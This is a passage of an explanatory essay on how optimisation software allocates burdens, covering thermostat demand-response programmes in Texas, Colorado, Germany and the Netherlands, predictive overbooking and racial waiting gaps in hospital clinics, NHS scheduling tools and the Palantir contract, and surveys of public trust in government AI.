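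Customers who get too hot can usually turn the thermostat back down, but doing so may have consequences. Xcel Energy's *Data Request No. 1-22* (2019), submitted to regulators in South Dakota, includes terms under which the company tracked how often customers opted out and could change their terms or remove them if they did so too often. Customers typically receive a credit on their electricity bill for taking part, but EnergyHub's Texas customers instead got an entry in a $5,000 prize draw each time.

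### Taking turns, or always the same homes

Suppose an operator has to cover the 30 MW shortfall for two hours, using 20,000 homes whose air conditioners draw 3 kW each. Together the air conditioners draw 60 MW, so half of them must be off at any moment. The software could alternate between two groups of 10,000 homes every 15 minutes, or it could switch off the air conditioners in the same 10,000 homes for the full two hours.

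| Rule | Reduction | Energy saved | Time without cooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking turns | 30 MW | 60 MWh | 1 hour in each of 20,000 homes |
| Always the same homes | 30 MW | 60 MWh | 2 hours in 10,000 homes, none in the rest |

Over eight such afternoons, the first rule takes eight hours of cooling from every household, while the second takes 16 hours from half of them and none from the rest. An objective function that counts only megawatts scores the two rules equally, so something as trivial as the order of names in a database could decide between them.

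An optimiser might even choose the fixed group over alternating groups, because homes that have just come back on may draw extra power to cool down, which reduces the saving from alternating. A company that pays a penalty for falling short would also have reason to pick the homes least likely to override. Some of those homes would be empty, but others would belong to people who do not know that they can override, or how.

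Programmers can prevent this with a constraint, such as a maximum of 30 minutes without cooling in any hour. They can also change the objective function to penalise long interruptions more heavily. If the penalty is the square of each home's hours without cooling, the total is 20,000 × 1² = 20,000 when 20,000 homes take turns losing one hour each, and 10,000 × 2² = 40,000 when the same 10,000 homes lose two hours each. Equal hours can still burden people unequally, because an hour without cooling matters far more to someone with a heart condition than it does in an empty flat.

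### Contracts in Texas and Colorado

In June 2021, during a week when ERCOT had asked Texans to save electricity, Karen Rogers of Galveston noticed that her home was uncomfortably hot. Her thermostat's log recorded a "saving event" started by the utility, according to KPRC 2's *Local residents say smart thermostats were controlled remotely* (2021). KFYO reported that Brandon English's wife and daughters woke from a nap sweating at home in Deer Park, near Houston, and that the alert reached his wife's phone only afterwards.

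Both households were in EnergyHub's programme. The company told KPRC 2 that every participant had actively agreed to the terms and could opt out of an event at any time. The utility, CenterPoint Energy, said that it had run a three-hour test on 16 June, one of two each year. The date and length match the English family's account, so the event that made their home hot was apparently this test.

EnergyHub may well have been right about the contract, but an agreement made in passing, in return for a chance in a prize draw, is easy to forget. The company recruited members partly through home-security dealers, and the English family had bought a security system a few years earlier. The right to override was also no use to people who were asleep and had received no warning.

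Texas later passed a law requiring a programme that does not affect the critical needs of vulnerable people (Texas Statutes, 2024), and the Public Utility Commission of Texas adopted a rule to put this into effect. Under the rule, the Texas Administrative Code's *Goal for Average Total Residential Load Reduction*, retailers' programmes must not harm customers who depend on electricity for medical reasons. Membership also ends when a customer changes retailer, which limits how long a forgotten agreement can last. The rule's conditions for these programmes do not include a right to override or a maximum temperature.

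The dispute in Colorado was about customers losing the ability to override their thermostats' settings. On a Tuesday in August 2022, Xcel Energy locked the thermostats of 22,000 customers for hours. Denver7's *Thousands of Xcel customers locked out of thermostats during 'energy emergency'* quotes Tony Talarico, who found his partner's thermostat stuck at 78 or 79°F (about 26°C). Other customers reported indoor temperatures as high as 88°F (31°C). Xcel's Emmett Romine replied that the programme was voluntary and that customers had accepted some loss of control in return for $100 on joining and $25 a year. He blamed the heat and an unexpected outage in Pueblo, and said that Xcel had never removed the override before in the programme's six years.

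Talarico said he had no idea that the company could lock him out. Three years earlier, Xcel had filed terms in South Dakota, taken from its Minnesota programme, that let customers opt out of "most" events. A careful reader could have inferred that some events allowed no opt-out, but customers whose overrides had worked for six years would have assumed that they could always opt out. Even in August 2026, the programme's enrolment page on the website Greater Grid stated that customers could opt out "at any time", while Google, whose thermostats can join, warned on its help page of rare "critical" events. By O'Neill's test, people who agree to adjustments they can reverse have not thereby consented to being locked out.

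### Germany's rule for heat pumps and chargers

In Germany, local network operators may limit the power of new heat pumps and private car chargers when the local grid is in acute danger of overloading, even if the household has not signed up for this. The national network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur (2023), set these rules under powers in section 14a of the Energy Industry Act, and they took effect on 1 January 2024. In return, operators may no longer refuse or delay connecting such devices because the local network is short of capacity.

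The limits on this power are much more specific than those in the American contracts. An operator cannot reduce a device below 4.2 kW, which is usually enough to charge a car in two hours for a 50-kilometre drive. Lights, cookers and other ordinary appliances are exempt. Households can let the operator limit each device, or accept a ceiling on their combined consumption and divide it among their devices themselves, counting any power from their own solar panels. They get a discount of either €110 to €190 a year or 60% off the network charge per unit.

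Operators must publish when and how they intervened, and must take repeated interventions into account when they plan new cables. Without the planning requirement, a company could save money by limiting its customers' demand every winter instead of strengthening the network. Under a temporary exception, operators without real-time measurements could make regular reductions based on forecasts for up to 24 months.

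Anyone who wants a new heat pump must make it controllable. Older devices without an existing control agreement are permanently exempt. Their owners can volunteer them, but the electricity supplier Ostrom tells customers that they cannot switch back. Any consent comes through the legislature that passed the act and through two rounds of consultation with interested parties. Households do not agree to the terms individually, but the terms are public and the same for everyone who buys the same device.

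Bundesnetzagentur's *Proceedings over failure to implement network tariff reductions for electric vehicles* (2026) reports that the regulator also threatened two network operators with fines, after complaints from consumers and companies, for not properly introducing the promised price reductions. Many of the complaints concerned cheaper rates at quiet times of day, which operators had owed their customers since April 2025. The two operators had until 30 September 2026 to comply. In Bovens's terms, they faced a forum that could impose consequences, whereas a Texan whose bedroom became hot had no obvious forum of this kind to turn to.

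### The Dutch Senate and the smart meter

A smart meter measures when a household uses electricity and can include a remote switch, but it does not turn anything down by itself. In 2008 the Dutch government proposed to put one in every home. *Smart metering and privacy in Europe* (Cuijpers and Koops, 2012) reports that, under the proposed bills, meters would send network operators a reading every 15 minutes for electricity and every hour for gas, and operators could cut off supply remotely, for example to customers who did not pay. Anyone who refused a meter would risk a fine of up to €17,000 or six months in prison.

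The directly elected lower house passed the bills in July 2008 with little debate about privacy, after the minister made changes that satisfied the data protection authority. The Dutch consumers' association then commissioned a legal study from Cuijpers and Koops. They concluded that compulsory meters with such detailed readings would violate the right to respect for private life and the home, because the government had not shown that such meters were necessary. European law required better information for consumers but did not require the meters to be compulsory.

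In the Senate, which the provincial councils elect, the minister offered to begin with a two-year trial in places such as new and renovated buildings (Eerste Kamer, *Energie-efficiëntie*, 2009), but this did not satisfy the senators. Some feared that hackers could intercept the data, according to *Dutch Senate blocks mandatory meters* (van Staden ten Brink, 2009). Cuijpers and Koops write that the compulsion and the threat of prison alarmed the Senate most. On 7 April 2009 the Senate declined to accept the bills unless the government changed them. Because the Senate cannot amend legislation, the minister had to send new bills through the lower house.

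The law parliament passed in February 2011 gave households four choices. They could keep the old meter, have a smart meter that the operator did not read remotely, accept a limited standard set of readings, or agree to more detailed ones. Those who agreed could withdraw at any time without penalty. This came closer to informed consent than anything in the American contracts, because households could also refuse without penalty and each option described a different use of the data.

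Part of that settlement ended on 1 January 2026, when Dutch households lost the right to refuse to replace an analogue meter, as the climate minister confirmed in an answer printed in the Tweede Kamer's *Aanhangsel van de Handelingen* (2026). The network operators' association, Netbeheer Nederland (2025), says analogue meters must be replaced because a meter must record separately the electricity a home takes and the electricity it feeds back. Households can still have the communication function turned off, or choose a digital meter and send in the readings themselves. This protects their data, but they must now accept a new meter, and compulsion had alarmed the senators most.

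### What enrolment figures can show

Few people join thermostat programmes, even when the programmes pay them. PolitiFact reported that about 33,000 of Austin Energy's 478,000 residential customers, or 7%, had enrolled in a programme that began in 2013. Xcel's programme had 22,000 members in 2022, less than 2% of the 1.3 million electricity customers that Boston 25 News reported the company had in Colorado. Many of those customers would not have had a suitable air conditioner and thermostat, so the share of eligible homes that enrolled was higher.

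Hledik and colleagues report that programmes elsewhere in the United States have passed 20%, which they attribute to adequate payment and good design. They estimate that the proposed Texan scheme would let retailers pay two to three times as much as they can now. In their projections for 2030, payments at that level would triple the demand that Texan homes can shed, and removing other barriers as well would raise it sevenfold. These figures are assumptions based on enrolment elsewhere and on planning studies, and the researchers call for more market research on how payment affects participation. Google and the electricity retailer NRG, which both have an interest in such programmes, paid for the study.

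The effect of override rights is harder to measure. Austin Energy, EnergyHub and Xcel all advertised an override but had very different results, so the right does not guarantee high enrolment. We cannot tell from their figures how many customers would have stayed away without it. A fair test would offer the same programme and payment to randomly chosen households, some with an override and some without, and count who joined and who remained a year later. The same design could test trust in the supplier by varying whether the invitation came from the utility, a thermostat maker or the city.

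Staying enrolled is weak evidence of trust. Rogers left the Texas programme once she discovered she was in it, which suggests that others stay because they have not noticed. Xcel's terms allowed it to remove people who overrode too often, so the remaining members would have looked more contented than everyone who had joined. Dutch figures on smart meters are a little more informative, since refusing is free. In surveys for CE Delft's (2026) study of network charges, at most 15% of consumers were considering turning off their meter's data transmission. This suggests most people tolerate remote reading when they have a real choice, though people who consider turning it off may not do so.

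### Blackouts, speed and unread contracts

One argument for automatic control is that a blackout does much more harm than making a living room two degrees warmer. A blackout stops lifts, fridges and medical equipment, and it affects people who refused to reduce their demand as much as those who agreed. Reductions also have to happen quickly, because frequency starts to fall within seconds when a large power station fails. If each of 20,000 households had to approve each reduction, the grid would fail before enough of them could reply.

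This is a strong argument for letting software start a reduction, but a weaker one for stopping people from ending it. The Texas test ran for three hours on a date CenterPoint had chosen, and the Colorado lockout also lasted hours, which left plenty of time to warn people or to release a household with a sick child. Xcel could fairly answer that if thousands of customers override on the hottest afternoon of the year, the reduction vanishes just when the grid needs it, and whole districts may have to be cut off next. But then the company is selling a firm commitment and should call it that. It could offer one contract with an override and another that pays customers more for giving it up.

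The objection to relying on contracts is that many of the people affected never made a decision. The tenant whose landlord enrolled her thermostat did not sign anything, and one person's tap on an app binds the whole household. Defaults and long terms make this worse because they make inattention look like agreement. In CE Delft's surveys, two thirds of customers held the supplier mainly responsible for explaining costs clearly, without their having to search for the information. A company that wants meaningful agreement from its customers could show the maximum temperature, the longest event and any exception to the override on the sign-up screen, and send a reminder before each summer.

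Even a customer who read all of that would not know whether the software rotates the reductions among homes. In Texas, retailers must tell ERCOT which homes' demand they reduced in each event, but ERCOT has to keep those records confidential and publishes only totals. The regulator's staff can request further data to assess the programmes, so they could find out whether the same 10,000 homes go without cooling every time, but the people in those homes could not.

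## Hospital scheduling: how software decides who waits

Patients in England missed about eight million of 124.5 million outpatient appointments in one year, or 6.4%, according to NHS England's *NHS AI expansion to help tackle missed appointments and improve waiting times* (2024). NHS England, which runs the National Health Service (NHS) there, put the cost at £1.2 billion a year. When a patient doesn't come, a doctor may sit idle during a slot that someone on the waiting list could have used. A clinic can send more reminders or help patients with travel. It can also overbook, as airlines do, though some patients will then have to wait when everybody turns up.

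### Predictive overbooking step by step

The simplest form of overbooking treats all patients alike. A clinic where one patient in five misses their appointment might book ten people into eight slots. Predictive overbooking also considers which patients are likely to miss theirs. Shanklin, Samorani and colleagues (2022), in *Ethical Redress of Racial Inequities in AI*, describe it as a prediction followed by an optimisation.

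A machine-learning model trained on past appointments predicts each patient's chance of attending. *Development of an evidence-based model for predicting patient, provider, and appointment factors* describes one such model at a rural American health system. Its developers used 1.26 million appointments, with data on each patient's age, ethnicity, language, postcode, insurance and appointment history. Every weekday the model scores all appointments in the next two weeks, and the scores are used to recommend zero, one or two extra bookings for each clinician's day.

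An optimiser then uses the predictions to assign patients to slots. It tries to minimise

cost = (waiting weight × patients' waiting) + (idle weight × staff idle time) + (overtime weight × staff overtime).

Double-booking a slot reduces the doctor's idle time but may increase patients' waiting time and staff overtime. A clinic that weights a minute of a doctor's idle time ten times as heavily as a minute of a patient's waiting will therefore double-book more often than one that weights them equally.

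Suppose a clinic must fit four patients into three half-hour slots and double-books the last one. Two of the patients each have a 90% chance of attending, and the other two each have a 60% chance. If both patients in the last slot come, one waits half an hour and the doctor finishes half an hour late. This happens 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9) if the slot goes to the two patients more likely to attend, but only 36% of the time (0.6 × 0.6) if it goes to the other two.

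| Who shares the last slot | Chance that both come | Average waiting | Average idle time | Average overtime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both patients at 0.9 | 81% | 24.3 min | 24.3 min | 24.3 min |
| One of each | 54% | 16.2 min | 16.2 min | 16.2 min |
| Both patients at 0.6 | 36% | 10.8 min | 10.8 min | 10.8 min |

Idle time equals overtime because an average of three patients come for three slots, so each half hour worked late matches one that went unused. Pairing the two patients at 0.6 gives the lowest totals on all three measures, so the optimiser will pair them whatever positive weights the clinic chooses.

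Those two patients then do all the waiting. When either of them comes, the other is there 60% of the time, so if the clinic sees them in random order, a patient who comes waits nine minutes on average. Patients with a 0.9 chance of attending never wait. Neither do patients who stay at home, so the burden falls on those who turned up, even though people sometimes defend the arrangement as a way to make unreliable patients bear the disruption they cause.

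In a longer session, the delay spreads to later patients. Shanklin and colleagues give an example with five patients and four slots, in which the patient booked straight after a double-booked pair is also likely to be kept waiting. The most efficient schedule gives that slot to another patient with a low predicted chance of attending.

Overbooking also helps patients, because more of them get an appointment. *Adaptive Double-Booking Strategy for Outpatient Scheduling Using Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites earlier research in which modest overbooking reduced unmet demand and made better use of slots, though it also increased waiting and overtime. Someone who has waited three months to see a specialist may gladly accept nine minutes in a corridor to be seen a week sooner. That is a reason to double-book some slots, but not to put the same people in them every time.

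### The racial gap in waiting

In *Overbooked and Overlooked*, Samorani, Harris and colleagues (2021) studied what predictive overbooking does when one racial group misses more appointments than others. They used data from about 40,000 appointments at a large outpatient clinic on the US East Coast, according to Jercich's news article *Study*. Healthcare Brew's *Black patients wait longer to see their doc* (2023) reports that about 60% of the clinic's patients were white and 30% Black. Black patients were less likely to attend, which earlier research attributes largely to low income and to obstacles such as transport and work.

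With standard scheduling methods, Black patients in the data set waited about 30% longer than other patients. The predictions were accurate and the objective function did not include race, but the software gave the worst slots to the patients least likely to attend, who were disproportionately Black. Samorani compared the predicted chance of missing an appointment to a credit score.

The researchers tried to reduce the racial gap by leaving out socio-economic details that can stand in for race, such as postcode, marital status and employment. A gap of 10% remained, because a patient's record of missed appointments also correlates with race. Someone who has missed three appointments because the bus was unreliable has a bad record even if her address is left out of the data. The schedules also became less efficient, because the model had less information to use in its predictions.

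The researchers then left the predictions alone and changed the objective function. In place of all patients' waiting, their "race-aware" version counts only the waiting of the racial group expected to wait longest:

cost = (waiting weight × waiting of the worst-off group) + (idle weight × idle time) + (overtime weight × overtime).

If Black patients are due to wait longer, the optimiser can reduce the first term only by giving them better slots. Once it has moved so many of them that the other group would wait longer, the term counts that group's waiting instead, so moving more has no benefit. Shanklin and colleagues compare the results of this and three other remedies.

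| Method | Extra waiting for Black patients | Loss of efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Standard predictive overbooking | about 30% | none |
| No individual predictions | none | 14% |
| Predictions without socio-economic data | 10% | 4% |
| Objective that counts the individuals expected to wait longest | 8% | 4% |
| Race-aware objective | not significant | 1% |

A loss of 1% is surprisingly small, given that in the four-patient clinic, putting one patient of each kind in the shared slot would raise every cost by half. A large clinic probably has many schedules that are almost equally good, and it has patients of both groups at every level of risk, so the optimiser can swap people without losing much. Another clinic could have fewer such swaps. The percentages come from computational experiments with one clinic's data, so they may not hold elsewhere.

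Harris called the method "a rare win-win-win situation" in INFORMS's *New Research Shows How to Overcome Racial Bias in Healthcare Systems* (2021). This is a little overstated. If total waiting stays the same, other patients must wait longer for Black patients to wait less. Suppose Black patients, who are 30% of the total, wait 19.5 minutes on average and the others wait 15. Equalising the two at 16.35 minutes shortens Black patients' average wait by 3.15 minutes and lengthens everyone else's by 1.35. Most people would think that a fair exchange.

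The method also equalises averages between groups but does nothing for individuals within them. A white patient with two jobs and no car still gets a poor slot, and may wait longer than before because the optimiser now double-books more people like him. The objective that counts the individuals expected to wait longest would protect him better, though it leaves a racial gap of 8%. Some clinics would be reluctant to use race. Shanklin and colleagues say American law restricts its use in lending, housing and hiring but not in health care, and they argue that ignoring race preserves the existing disparity. Their results support this argument, at least for this clinic.

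In *Machine Learning and Racial Bias in Medical Appointment Scheduling*, Samorani warns that a patient who has had a bad experience, such as a long wait, may be less inclined to return. If she stays away next time, the model will lower her predicted chance of attending, and the optimiser will give her another bad slot.

### Missed-appointment tools in the English NHS

Mid and South Essex NHS Foundation Trust, which runs hospitals for 1.2 million people, piloted software from the company Deep Medical that predicts who is likely to miss an appointment and why (NHS England, *NHS pilots artificial intelligence software to cut missed hospital appointments*, 2023). The software offers people times that suit them, such as evenings for those who cannot leave work. It also arranges "back-up bookings", which TriplePundit's *AI Is Tackling One of Healthcare's Biggest Problems* likens to airline overbooking.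 The article quotes a founder's estimate that these bookings fill about 45% of the slots that would still have gone unused.

NHS England reported that missed appointments fell by 30% in six months, that the pilot prevented 377 of them and that the trust saw 1,910 additional patients. It then extended the software to ten more trusts. The figures are hard to reconcile. If 377 was 30% of the total, patients still missed only about 880 appointments, so more than half of the 1,910 additional patients must have been seen in other slots, such as cancelled ones. NHS England also gave no figures for comparable clinics without the software, and did not report how often both patients turned up for a shared slot or how long they then waited.

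Deep Medical's founders say they use about 200 factors, including the weather and access to public transport, but no patient records. Excluding records protects medical privacy but does less to prevent unequal waiting, because transport and jobs are among the reasons Black patients were less likely to attend the American clinic. It is not known whether a similar gap exists in Essex, and the trust would have to compare waiting times between groups of patients to measure it.

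Sheffield Children's hospital used the same sort of prediction to help families attend. It sent an extra text message offering support to families with at least a 50% chance of missing an appointment. Over a year, this group missed just under 6,500 appointments, compared with the 8,581 the trust had expected. Staff also contacted families with at least an 85% chance of missing an appointment. In 13 weeks, they paid for transport or parking for 152 families and moved 129 appointments to better times. They estimated that five more children from this group attended each week. This gain is modest for the effort involved, but it did not make anyone wait longer. Both results depend on the hospital's estimate of what would have happened otherwise.

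Lindsay, Ellis and colleagues (2026) argue in *What are we missing?* that health services should focus more on the people who miss appointments and less on the lost slots. They cite a study of 550,083 patients of Scottish family doctors, in which 19% missed two or more appointments a year. Those patients tended to be poorer and sicker, and more of them died early. The researchers point out that an overbooked clinic depends on some patients not coming, and can count a sick person's absence as a successful prediction. They also ask whether elaborate models are needed, since the best predictor of a missed appointment is usually an earlier one.

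Their criticism of NHS policy rests partly on an informal review of news coverage, which tends to contain the harshest language, and Sheffield's programme was kinder than the approach they describe. But they are right about the objective, because software that minimises unused slots counts a timely cancellation as a success even if the patient still needs treatment.

### Operating theatres and the Federated Data Platform

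Scheduling an operating theatre also requires deciding what to count. Suppose a surgical team has four hours, enough for six short operations or one long one. Software that maximises the number of operations will always choose the six short ones. The patient who needs the long operation could wait indefinitely unless the software also gives weight to urgency and time already waited, or has to keep every wait below a set maximum.

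Many English hospitals can now schedule operations with software on the Federated Data Platform, which links patient and hospital data across the NHS. Hospitals also use the platform to manage waiting lists and discharge patients. In 2023, NHS England awarded a seven-year contract for the platform, worth up to £330 million, to a group led by the American company Palantir. Staff still make many of the decisions, so the platform only partly automates them.

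Palantir has claimed that the platform is helping to deliver 99,000 more operations. The campaign group Foxglove replied that nearly a third of the trusts using the theatre tool performed fewer procedures after introducing it, as The Week's *Palantir's controversial NHS contract* reports. Neither figure shows what effect the software had, because the number of operations also depends on staff, beds and strikes. In June 2026 NHS England conceded on its website that its before-and-after comparisons could not show cause and effect. The Office for Statistics Regulation welcomed the change in *NHS England Federated Data Platform (FDP)* and secured a promise to put a similar warning on the main page about the platform's benefits.

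A better test compares hospitals that have a tool with hospitals that do not. The Health Foundation (2026), a research charity, did this for OPTICA, the platform's tool for planning discharges. NHS England had reported that delays for patients staying more than a week fell by about 14% in trusts that adopted it. The charity found no meaningful difference between trusts with and without OPTICA. Performance in the trusts that adopted OPTICA had already been improving slowly, and it continued to improve at about the same rate afterwards. NHS England had presented one trust as a success, with a 37% reduction in delays for its longest-staying patients, but the trust's performance had deteriorated markedly by the charity's measure. The charity added that staff might still find the tool useful in other ways.

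According to The Week, 139 trusts were "live" on the platform in June 2026, but an official said that 52 of them did not use a single application.

Much of the opposition concerned the supplier, Palantir. The British Medical Association, the doctors' union, voted in 2025 to call the company an "unacceptable choice", and critics objected to its work for the Israeli military and US immigration enforcement. In The Independent's *Doctors against Palantir's NHS software put 'ideology over patient interest'*, Louis Mosley, the company's UK head, replied that hospital trusts control who has access to their data. A year later the National Data Guardian, an independent official who advises on the use of health data, asked NHS England how Palantir staff had gained access to identifiable patient information. She had not known that outside staff could see it, according to Digital Health's *Data guardian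 seeks clarification on Palantir patient data access* (2026).

In July 2026 the House of Commons Health and Social Care Committee urged ministers to prepare to replace Palantir's NHS platform when a break clause allowed it in early 2027. It warned of "serious mistrust" of Palantir among the public, in a letter described in a news article reposted by SoylentNews. But on 16 November the health minister James Frith told MPs that the contract would run until 2029 and that the search for a successor would begin in the second half of 2027 (Stan, 2026, *UK to end Palantir's NHS contract in 2029, not now*). He wanted to avoid dependence on one supplier but did not say whether Palantir could bid again. The New Arab's *UK says to end Palantir health service contract in 2029* gives the end date as March 2029.

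Imperial College London is evaluating the platform for NHS England, and its final report is due in 2029. If the new procurement takes the expected 18 months, officials will have written the requirements, and may have chosen the winner, before they can learn from that report. The National Audit Office, the public spending watchdog, is expected to publish a separate review this winter.

The public learned a lot about Palantir from these disputes, and something about whether the tools worked, but much less about how the theatre software ranks patients. A different supplier could take over in 2029 and rank them the same way.

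### The liver-offering scheme

A ranking can have serious effects that no patient on the list could detect. Since 2018, NHS Blood and Transplant, which allocates donated organs in the United Kingdom, has used a score to decide who is offered a liver from most donors who have died in hospital. The software estimates each patient's survival over the next five years with and without the transplant, for everyone on the main adult list. The patient with the largest difference between the two estimates comes first.

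The five-year limit affects young patients most. Suppose a 30-year-old would live three years without a transplant and 40 with one, while a 65-year-old would live one year without and 12 with. The transplant would give the younger patient 37 extra years and the older one 11. But the formula counts only the first five years, so the younger patient's gain is counted as two years and the older patient's as four, and the older patient gets the offer.

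A short horizon makes predictions more reliable and favours people who would otherwise die soon. But it also gives young patients no credit for the decades of life they might gain, and many people would want to debate that choice. Patients could tell only that they had not been offered a liver. The Financial Times brought the problem to wide public attention in 2023, and academic researchers later tested how the score changed with a patient's age.

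### What a patient sees

An outpatient sees even less of the rule that determines her wait. Her appointment letter gives a date and time, and she finds out how long she will wait only on the day. The letter does not state the software's estimate of her chance of attending, whether another patient has the same slot, or how the software weighed her waiting time against the doctor's idle time.

She also could not discover the racial gap by paying attention. If other patients wait 15 minutes and she waits 19.5, the difference is too small to notice on a single visit, and one late-running consultation would hide it. Someone would have to compare thousands of appointments to find it. An explanation of her own booking, such as "you had a low predicted chance of attending", could be true without revealing the gap. In citizens' juries on explanation in health care and survey experiments using skin-cancer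 prediction, people give their views on software that informs medical decisions, where a patient at least has a result to question.

Defenders of scheduling software can reply that human booking clerks also favour some patients. A clerk may find an early slot for someone who is polite, persistent or known to her, and put a difficult caller at the end of the day, and she is unlikely to write down why. Software applies the same formula to everyone, and its owner can run it on last year's patients to see who would have waited. Samorani and colleagues could measure the gap, change one term in the objective function and measure again, which nobody could do with the habits of twenty clerks.

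This is a good argument for software whose records somebody examines, but it is less persuasive when a hospital buys a tool and looks only at the number of empty slots. A biased formula can affect patients at every clinic that uses it, not just at one clinic as a biased clerk would. Clerks can also respond to things the data leave out. A clerk may give another slot to a patient who rings to say that her bus was cancelled, but the attendance records used to train a model may show only that she missed her appointment.

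A hospital could settle much of the argument over scheduling software by letting clerks book some clinics and software book others, then measuring waiting times by race, age and income in both. It would have to keep each prediction the software made, record which slots were double-booked, and give the results to someone other than the team that bought the software.

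## How people come to trust a system they cannot inspect

Patients cannot see the formula that double-books their appointments, and households cannot see whose air conditioners the software turns down. They must base their opinions of such systems on other things, such as the reputation of the hospital, a bad experience with a benefits office or a general dislike of computers. Researchers use surveys to measure how favourable those opinions are, and experiments to find out what changes them. They rarely ask directly about trust, and usually ask instead whether people support, accept or prefer an automated service, or feel confident about it.

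### Present levels

In 2025 the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, asked people in its member countries about six things that government agencies might achieve with AI. According to its report *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in the public sector* (2026), 43% were confident of getting services better tailored to their needs, and 42% expected lower costs. Fewer thought that people would keep the final say over critical decisions (37%), that treatment would be fair (35%), that agencies would be open about their use of AI (34%) or that they would protect personal information (32%). Of those asked, 35% were confident of none of the six, and 22% were confident of five or six.

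The OECD calls the 35% "very skeptical", which is too strong for some of them. Respondents answered on a scale from 0 to 10, and only answers of 6 or more counted as confident. The 35% therefore includes anyone who answered 5 or "don't know" to all six questions, along with the firmest opponents. On each question, up to a quarter of people gave one of those two answers.

Scepticism was more common among people with less education (42%) than among the highly educated (28%). It also rose with age, from 24% of people under 30 to 41% of those aged 50 and over. Older people trust their national governments slightly more than younger people do, so their doubts probably have more to do with the technology than with the state.

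People in Switzerland became less accepting of AI decisions as AI became more familiar. *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (Baumann, Urman and colleagues, 2025) compares answers to the same questions from about 1,500 people in early 2022 and about 1,500 in the summer of 2023, after the launch of ChatGPT. The share of answers calling an AI decision "not acceptable at all" rose from 24% to 30%, averaged over seven kinds of decision. The share wanting only humans to decide rose from 18% to 26%. Two thirds of the answers in 2023 still favoured a mix of human and machine, so much of the opposition was to software deciding alone.

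The Swiss surveys are a reason not to expect public education alone to make people much more accepting of AI. By the second survey, 96% of respondents had heard of ChatGPT and 45% had tried it, yet acceptance had fallen. The surveys cannot prove that ChatGPT caused the decline, since much else happened in those 17 months. In the OECD survey, about three in ten people who said they could explain AI to others were very optimistic about government use of it, compared with one in ten of those who did not know the term, but this may be because people who like technology learn more about it.

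### The organisation and its suppliers

People who cannot judge the software can still judge whoever runs it. Wenzelburger, König and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms in the public sector*, surveyed 2,661 members of a German online panel. They randomly assigned each person to read about software that predicts either burglaries, so that police can watch the areas at risk, or skin cancer, so that doctors can screen the patients at risk. They then measured support for such software on a scale from 0 to 1, along with trust in the institutions responsible, which were parliament, the courts, the police and the public administration for burglary, and the health ministry, the health system, doctors and hospitals for skin cancer.

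After controlling for age, education, attitudes to technology and other differences, the researchers estimated that people with the highest possible trust supported the burglary software by 0.11 more, and the skin-cancer software by 0.15 more, than people with the lowest. The researchers also showed some respondents examples of software that caught 5 to 15% of burglaries or cancers, and showed others examples that caught 85 to 95%. The higher detection rate raised support by only about 0.03.

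Trust outweighs performance here partly because the comparison is between the two ends of the trust scale, and few people are at either end. A person one standard deviation above the average in trust would be expected to support the software by about 0.03 more than the average person. Even this fairly ordinary difference in trust goes with as much extra support as a ninefold improvement in the software.

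However, the study randomized only the performance figures. People who trust the police may also worry less about surveillance or be more content with government, so the study does not prove that a police force could raise support for its software by becoming more trusted. Unease about machines replacing people was the best predictor of support, ahead of both trust and performance. Support was about 0.6 lower for burglary and 0.4 lower for skin cancer among the most uneasy respondents than among the least uneasy.

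The OECD found the same link between trust and optimism about AI when it compared individuals, but not when it compared countries. More than 40% of people in Norway, Estonia and the United Kingdom had low confidence in government AI, while Korea and Switzerland were notably more positive. The two findings are compatible. Suppose that in country A, people who trust the government are confident of three of the six expectations and people who don't are confident of one, while in country B the figures are four and two. If 75% of people trust the government in A and 25% in B, both countries average 2.5, even though trusting people are more optimistic within each country.

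The strongest predictor in the OECD's analysis was confidence that the government would regulate new technologies appropriately. The OECD thinks this could lead to a "virtuous cycle", in which better governance makes AI more trustworthy, which then increases trust. That may happen, but the survey is weak evidence for it because the questions about regulating technology and using it are so alike. Somebody who thinks the government handles technology well will tend to answer both positively.

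People also care who supplies the system. Horvath, James and colleagues (2023), in *Citizens' acceptance of artificial intelligence in public services*, asked 2,143 UK residents to choose between imaginary systems for issuing permits. People were about 5 percentage points less likely to choose a visa system if its algorithm was developed by a private company rather than the Home Office, the interior ministry. They were about as likely to choose one with an algorithm from university researchers as one with the government's own. The experiment didn't name a company, and people could well react more strongly to a supplier they already dislike, as they did to Palantir in the English health service.

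### The purpose and the kind of task

How much people care about a problem also affects their support for software that addresses it. In the German survey, support for the burglary software was 0.17 higher among respondents who valued security most than among those who valued it least. Support for the skin-cancer software differed by the same amount between those who valued health most and those who valued it least. It was also 0.09 higher among respondents who were very worried about getting skin cancer than among those who were not worried at all.

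A person with more to gain from solving a problem has more reason to try something new. But the importance of a problem is not evidence that a particular piece of software solves it. Someone who badly wants shorter hospital waiting lists may welcome predictive overbooking without asking whether it shortens them, or which patients wait longer because of it.

Studies reviewed by Wenzelburger and colleagues repeatedly found that people accept algorithms more readily for technical and routine tasks than for tasks that need human judgement. Similarly, the 329 people in Gesk and Leyer's study preferred AI for general public services and humans for individual ones.

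Traffic signals ought to be among the easier automated systems to accept, because they serve everybody at once and timing them looks like a purely technical job. People might be less comfortable with the software, though, if they knew the weights it uses. Appointment scheduling is harder to classify, because the patient sees a booking made for her, while the software optimises the whole day's clinic.

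The kind of task only partly predicts people's attitudes to automation. The survey study *Automation scenarios* (2024) put three cases to about 4,500 people in Estonia, Germany and Sweden in late 2021, including software that sorts job seekers into groups for training and support, and software that scores the risk of a child coming to harm at home. Respondents viewed the child-welfare software more favourably, with average attitudes between 2.8 and 2.9 on a scale from 1 to 4, compared with 2.3 to 2.5 for the employment software, even though judging a family surely takes at least as much human understanding as judging a job seeker.

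Perhaps respondents put children's safety first, or were reassured that a high score led to a home visit by a social worker. The comparison is rough because the researchers asked about different statements in each case. Differences between countries were small and showed no consistent pattern. Germans were the most favourable to the employment software and the least favourable to the child-welfare software.

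Horvath and colleagues found tentative evidence that people sometimes want less human judgement. One of their imaginary councils gave out parking permits according to need and caring responsibilities, and its officials had a lot of discretion. Respondents slightly preferred an official to make a quarter of the decision rather than none of it, but giving the official a larger share did not increase support further. Respondents may have feared favouritism, much as defenders of scheduling software worry that booking clerks will favour patients they like. The effect was small and only weakly significant.

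### Performance, alone and side by side

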